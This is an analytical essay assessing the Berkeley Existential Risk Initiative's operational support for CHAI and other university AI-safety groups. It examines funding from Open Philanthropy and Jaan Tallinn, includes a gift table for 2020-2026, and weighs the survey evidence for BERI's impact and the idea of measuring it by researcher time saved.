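BERI had done the slow work of vetting tasks and finding a developer before anyone sent an email. Its director asked how much each task mattered and whether someone else could do it. BERI was already paying the developer, so Milli had no contract to arrange. At the time, CHAI was trying to hire its own web contractor through the university. It would have had a website without BERI, which provided a developer for the months until CHAI had its own.

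Gianna Kone, an assistant to CHAI's director Stuart Russell, had worked with BERI's event coordinator on CHAI's first conference. She hoped for a lasting arrangement with an outside group that knew Berkeley's contacts and policies.

BERI's machine learning engineers did part of the research, unlike a web developer, who takes a chore away from researchers. BERI wanted the engineers to clean up software, reproduce published results, turn theoretical algorithms into working code, and measure which algorithms worked better. The proposal also mentioned one product, AI virtual assistant software, from which CHAI expected to learn something about controlling advanced AI.

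### Who paid for the work with CHAI

Open Philanthropy paid for most of the early work, starting with a $403,890 grant in July 2017. In January 2019 it added $250,000 for machine learning engineers, after professors and students persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. A third grant of $705,000 in November 2019 brought the total to $1,358,890.

Tallinn's December 2017 gift was for the grants programme, so he shouldn't get credit for the web developer, the conference or the engineers. The web developer and the conference came before that gift, and Open Philanthropy funded the engineers. Some of his early money may have helped pay BERI's general costs, but no dated gift from him for the work with CHAI appears before late 2020.

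That gift was the $247,000 that CHAI had credited to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF lists Tallinn as the donor in its recommendations but describes the gift as general support for BERI. By 2023, Tallinn had made three more gifts for the work with CHAI, bringing his total to $1,294,000, close to the sum of Open Philanthropy's first three grants.

Other donors also continued to support CHAI. In the second half of 2021, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $250,000 for the CHAI collaboration, $2,000 more than Tallinn gave in the same round. Open Philanthropy later granted $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing.

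Tallinn gave CHAI even more through the university. In late 2020, SFF recommended that he give $779,000 for CHAI, and in early 2021 it recommended $898,000 for Critch's research there, both payable to the UC Berkeley Foundation. Critch had helped develop the method behind these recommendations, so the second gift raises the same concern about conflicts of interest as BERI's grants to CFAR. The two gifts also show that BERI's support supplemented CHAI's university funding.

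### The spread to other universities

BERI intended to serve other universities from the start. In 2017 it was planning small projects with FHI at Oxford, whose research director hoped to benefit as BERI grew. BERI expanded its university work after Sawyer Bernath began running the organization in 2020. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 in general support to help BERI start new collaborations, and Tallinn gave $20,000 for work with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

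Tallinn's larger contribution came in the first half of 2021, when SFF recommended four gifts from him totaling $1,101,000 for groups at Oxford, Stanford and Cambridge. McCaleb added only $48,000 for the same groups. Tallinn therefore deserves much more credit for BERI's growth beyond Berkeley than for its early work with CHAI.

By January 2022, BERI had 14 university collaborations. It took on new ones through open application rounds. In its 2022 call, it offered to buy equipment, food and software, maintain an Uber account for travel, and hire experts to help with research. BERI (2024) counted 37 university groups at the start of 2024. It had added twice as many collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year, while its full-time core staff grew from one person to two.

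Some of the groups needed little money. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, led at MIT by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former CHAI student. It also gave $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT lab, which works on interaction between people and AI, and $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $70,000 to accept more groups for 2024. A group that receives $10,000 a year through BERI must have other funding, so it is hard to trace any particular result to BERI.

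### Tallinn's gifts to BERI since 2020

The table shows Tallinn's gifts to BERI that SFF has recommended, in thousands of dollars. SFF held two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and one a year after that. Where there were two rounds in a year, the table combines them.

| Project | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 247 | 248 | 168 | 631 | – | – | – | 1,294 |
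| Oxford China Policy Lab | – | – | 10 | 1 | 219 | 480 | 149 | 859 |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Berkeley | – | – | – | 522 | – | 141 | 57 | 720 |
| ILINA Program | – | – | – | – | – | 369 | 121 | 490 |
| FHI | – | 478 | – | – | – | – | – | 478 |
| MATS, including its London branch | – | – | – | 442 | – | – | – | 442 |
| BERI, general support | – | – | – | 60 | 126 | – | 221 | 407 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | – | 333 | – | – | – | – | – | 333 |
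| Collaborations listed as ALL, SRL and DMIP | – | – | 150 | 52 | 66 | – | – | 268 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI | – | 253 | – | – | – | – | – | 253 |
| GreenEarth | – | – | – | – | – | – | 197 | 197 |
| Conflict Superintelligence Institute | – | – | – | – | – | – | 186 | 186 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 20 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | 57 |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | – | – | – | – | – | – | 19 | 19 |
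| **Total** | **267** | **1,349** | **328** | **1,708** | **411** | **990** | **950** | **6,003** |

The table leaves out $1,025,000 in matching pledges from 2025 and 2026, which Tallinn pays only if the projects raise money elsewhere.

These are recommendations, but for the first two years they match the payments exactly. The $20,000 that Founders Pledge paid BERI in 2020 equals Tallinn's gift for Cambridge that spring, and the next six gifts on SFF's list add up to the $1,596,000 that Founders Pledge paid for six purposes in 2021. Tallinn therefore almost certainly funded both payments in full. This makes it very probable that the SFF money listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's page on BERI was also his, which would put his total by July 2022 above $8.6 million.

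The later figures don't match. Founders Pledge paid BERI $1,570,000 from 2022 to 2024, while SFF recommended that Tallinn give it $2,447,000 in those years' rounds. He may have paid the rest another way or after 2024, or some of the gifts may never have been made.

Only $407,000 of the $6 million was for BERI to spend as it chose, or $654,000 if the 2020 gift counts as general support. Tallinn mostly selected particular groups to fund, on the advice of SFF's assessors, and BERI held and spent the money for them. By 2026 he was no longer the largest donor to BERI and its projects on SFF's list. Dustin Moskovitz gave $2,065,000 in the 2026 round, including $1,246,000 for Oxford China Policy Lab, while Tallinn gave $950,000.

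The kind of project BERI supports has also changed. On its 2026 home page, BERI offers financial management, staff administration and legal compliance both to university groups and to "fiscally sponsored projects", which MATS once was. SFF's latest rounds fit this shift. The largest gifts from Tallinn in 2025 went to Oxford China Policy Lab and the ILINA Program, which SFF lists under their own names rather than as collaborations with BERI.

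Several of the groups that BERI supported have since closed or left. FHI closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI left FHI and now receives SFF's money through its own charity. MATS began under the Stanford initiative's name, and BERI still received Tallinn's gifts for it in 2023. From 2024 SFF sent them to the programme's own charity, MATS Research, Inc. BERI held money for the Centre and MATS in their early years, which may have helped them more than any single purchase. However, both had other backers who might have found another organisation to do this.

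### Evidence of results

BERI reported more than $4 million in support for university groups by mid-2022, and in its 2023 call it raised the figure to more than $6 million. This was about a quarter to a third of its total spending, which was $13.3 million by the end of 2021 and $16.7 million a year later. BERI now claims on its home page to have spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017. That figure must include its grants to other charities and the money for MATS, since its entire spending to the end of 2024 was $31.2 million.

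The best evidence on whether the help mattered is a survey from January 2022. BERI sent it to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 collaborations, and received 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would probably not have happened otherwise, 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort, and 1% had been made slower or harder by BERI. BERI seems to have made little difference to the remaining projects, about a tenth of the total.

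Making a third of its clients' projects possible would be a very good result for a service like this, but the figure rests on people's guesses about what would have happened without free help that they presumably wanted to keep. Nobody compared the groups BERI supported with similar groups it didn't. BERI also chose whom to ask and favoured people it had helped recently. If the 30 people who didn't reply would all have answered zero to the first question, the 35% would fall to 17%. The averages also weight every respondent equally, whether BERI had helped with one project or twenty.

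Nearly all the comments are warm. Respondents praised BERI's speed and willingness to experiment, and one doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI. One complained that BERI's advice was good only about 90% of the time. Another lost BERI's support when they left a research group, and had to move their operations elsewhere. This shows a weakness in tying help to a university group, since early-career researchers move often. The low figure for harm is believable, because 22 of the 23 people who answered that question said zero, and anonymity made it easy to say otherwise.

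BERI has published annual reports for 2020 to 2023, which it describes as qualitative summaries of its activities. The reports for 2020 and 2021 ended with predictions about what BERI would do the next year, and for 2024 it added a list of goals. Few charities publish predictions like these, which readers can use to check how well BERI understands its own operations, but not whether the research it supported was good.

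CHAI produced 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, and six of its students finished their doctorates, according to Russell's (2022) *CHAI Progress Report*. But CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and five staff of its own, so BERI can take credit for only a small part of this work. The papers' author lists don't help much in identifying that part. Russell credits a paper on attacking game-playing AI systems to CHAI members without saying who paid them. Critch co-wrote some of CHAI's papers, but he was also a CHAI researcher, so his name on a paper isn't evidence that BERI's services contributed to it.

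BERI's contribution to software is easier to trace when BERI commissioned the work. According to Timelines Wiki, BERI commissioned the programmer Michael Keenan in December 2017 to build an add-on that converts Google Docs into Markdown, a simple format that many blogs use. BERI can fairly claim credit for this tool. It is useful to researchers who publish online, but it is very different from the machine learning software proposed in 2017.

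Open Philanthropy's repeated grants suggest that it saw nothing alarming. It may have seen better evidence than the public has, since BERI had promised to share its private records with funders. However, Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grants concern what CHAI needed and what BERI might do, and BERI's staff reviewed the write-ups of the early grants before publication.

SFF's list shows that in 2023 it recommended $380,000 from Tallinn for the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, payable to the university. In 2026 the laboratory's money was to go to BERI instead. Tallinn's money for the Stanford initiative also moved, from the university in late 2020 to BERI a few months later. Both groups could already receive gifts through their universities, so someone probably thought BERI would handle the money better. This is more persuasive than praise in a survey,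 because choosing BERI meant not using the university for that gift. But it is evidence only that BERI is convenient, and the value of that convenience depends on the value of the research.

### Saved time as a measure

In 2017 BERI suggested judging its work partly by how many hours it saved researchers and how many interruptions it prevented. The case for this is reasonable. BERI doesn't choose the research questions, and if it picks good researchers, the hours it saves them go to good research. A funder can also learn within months how many hours BERI saved, whereas the value of a paper on AI safety may stay unclear for decades.

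If an hour of a researcher's time is worth $100, BERI would have had to save 4,039 hours to justify Open Philanthropy's first grant of $403,890. Over the 18 months that BERI budgeted for, that is about 52 hours a week. Website changes could not have saved nearly that much time. For a group as large as CHAI was in 2022, with about 40 faculty and researchers, it would be a little over an hour per person per week, which good engineers and event staff might well save. CHAI was smaller in 2017, so BERI would have had to save more time per person.

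Counting hours saved leaves out what may be BERI's most valuable work, the projects that would not happen without it. A workshop that takes place only because BERI organised it saves no time for the researchers who attend. About a third of the projects were of this kind, by the survey's estimate. The measure also treats every saved hour as well spent, however the researcher uses it, and the hours would be estimated by the people who got the free help.

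BERI presumably knows which groups it narrowly turned down in its 2022 and 2023 application rounds, and it could learn more by comparing their later work with that of the groups it narrowly accepted. The numbers would be small and the groups very different from one another, but the comparison would at least include researchers who worked without BERI's support.
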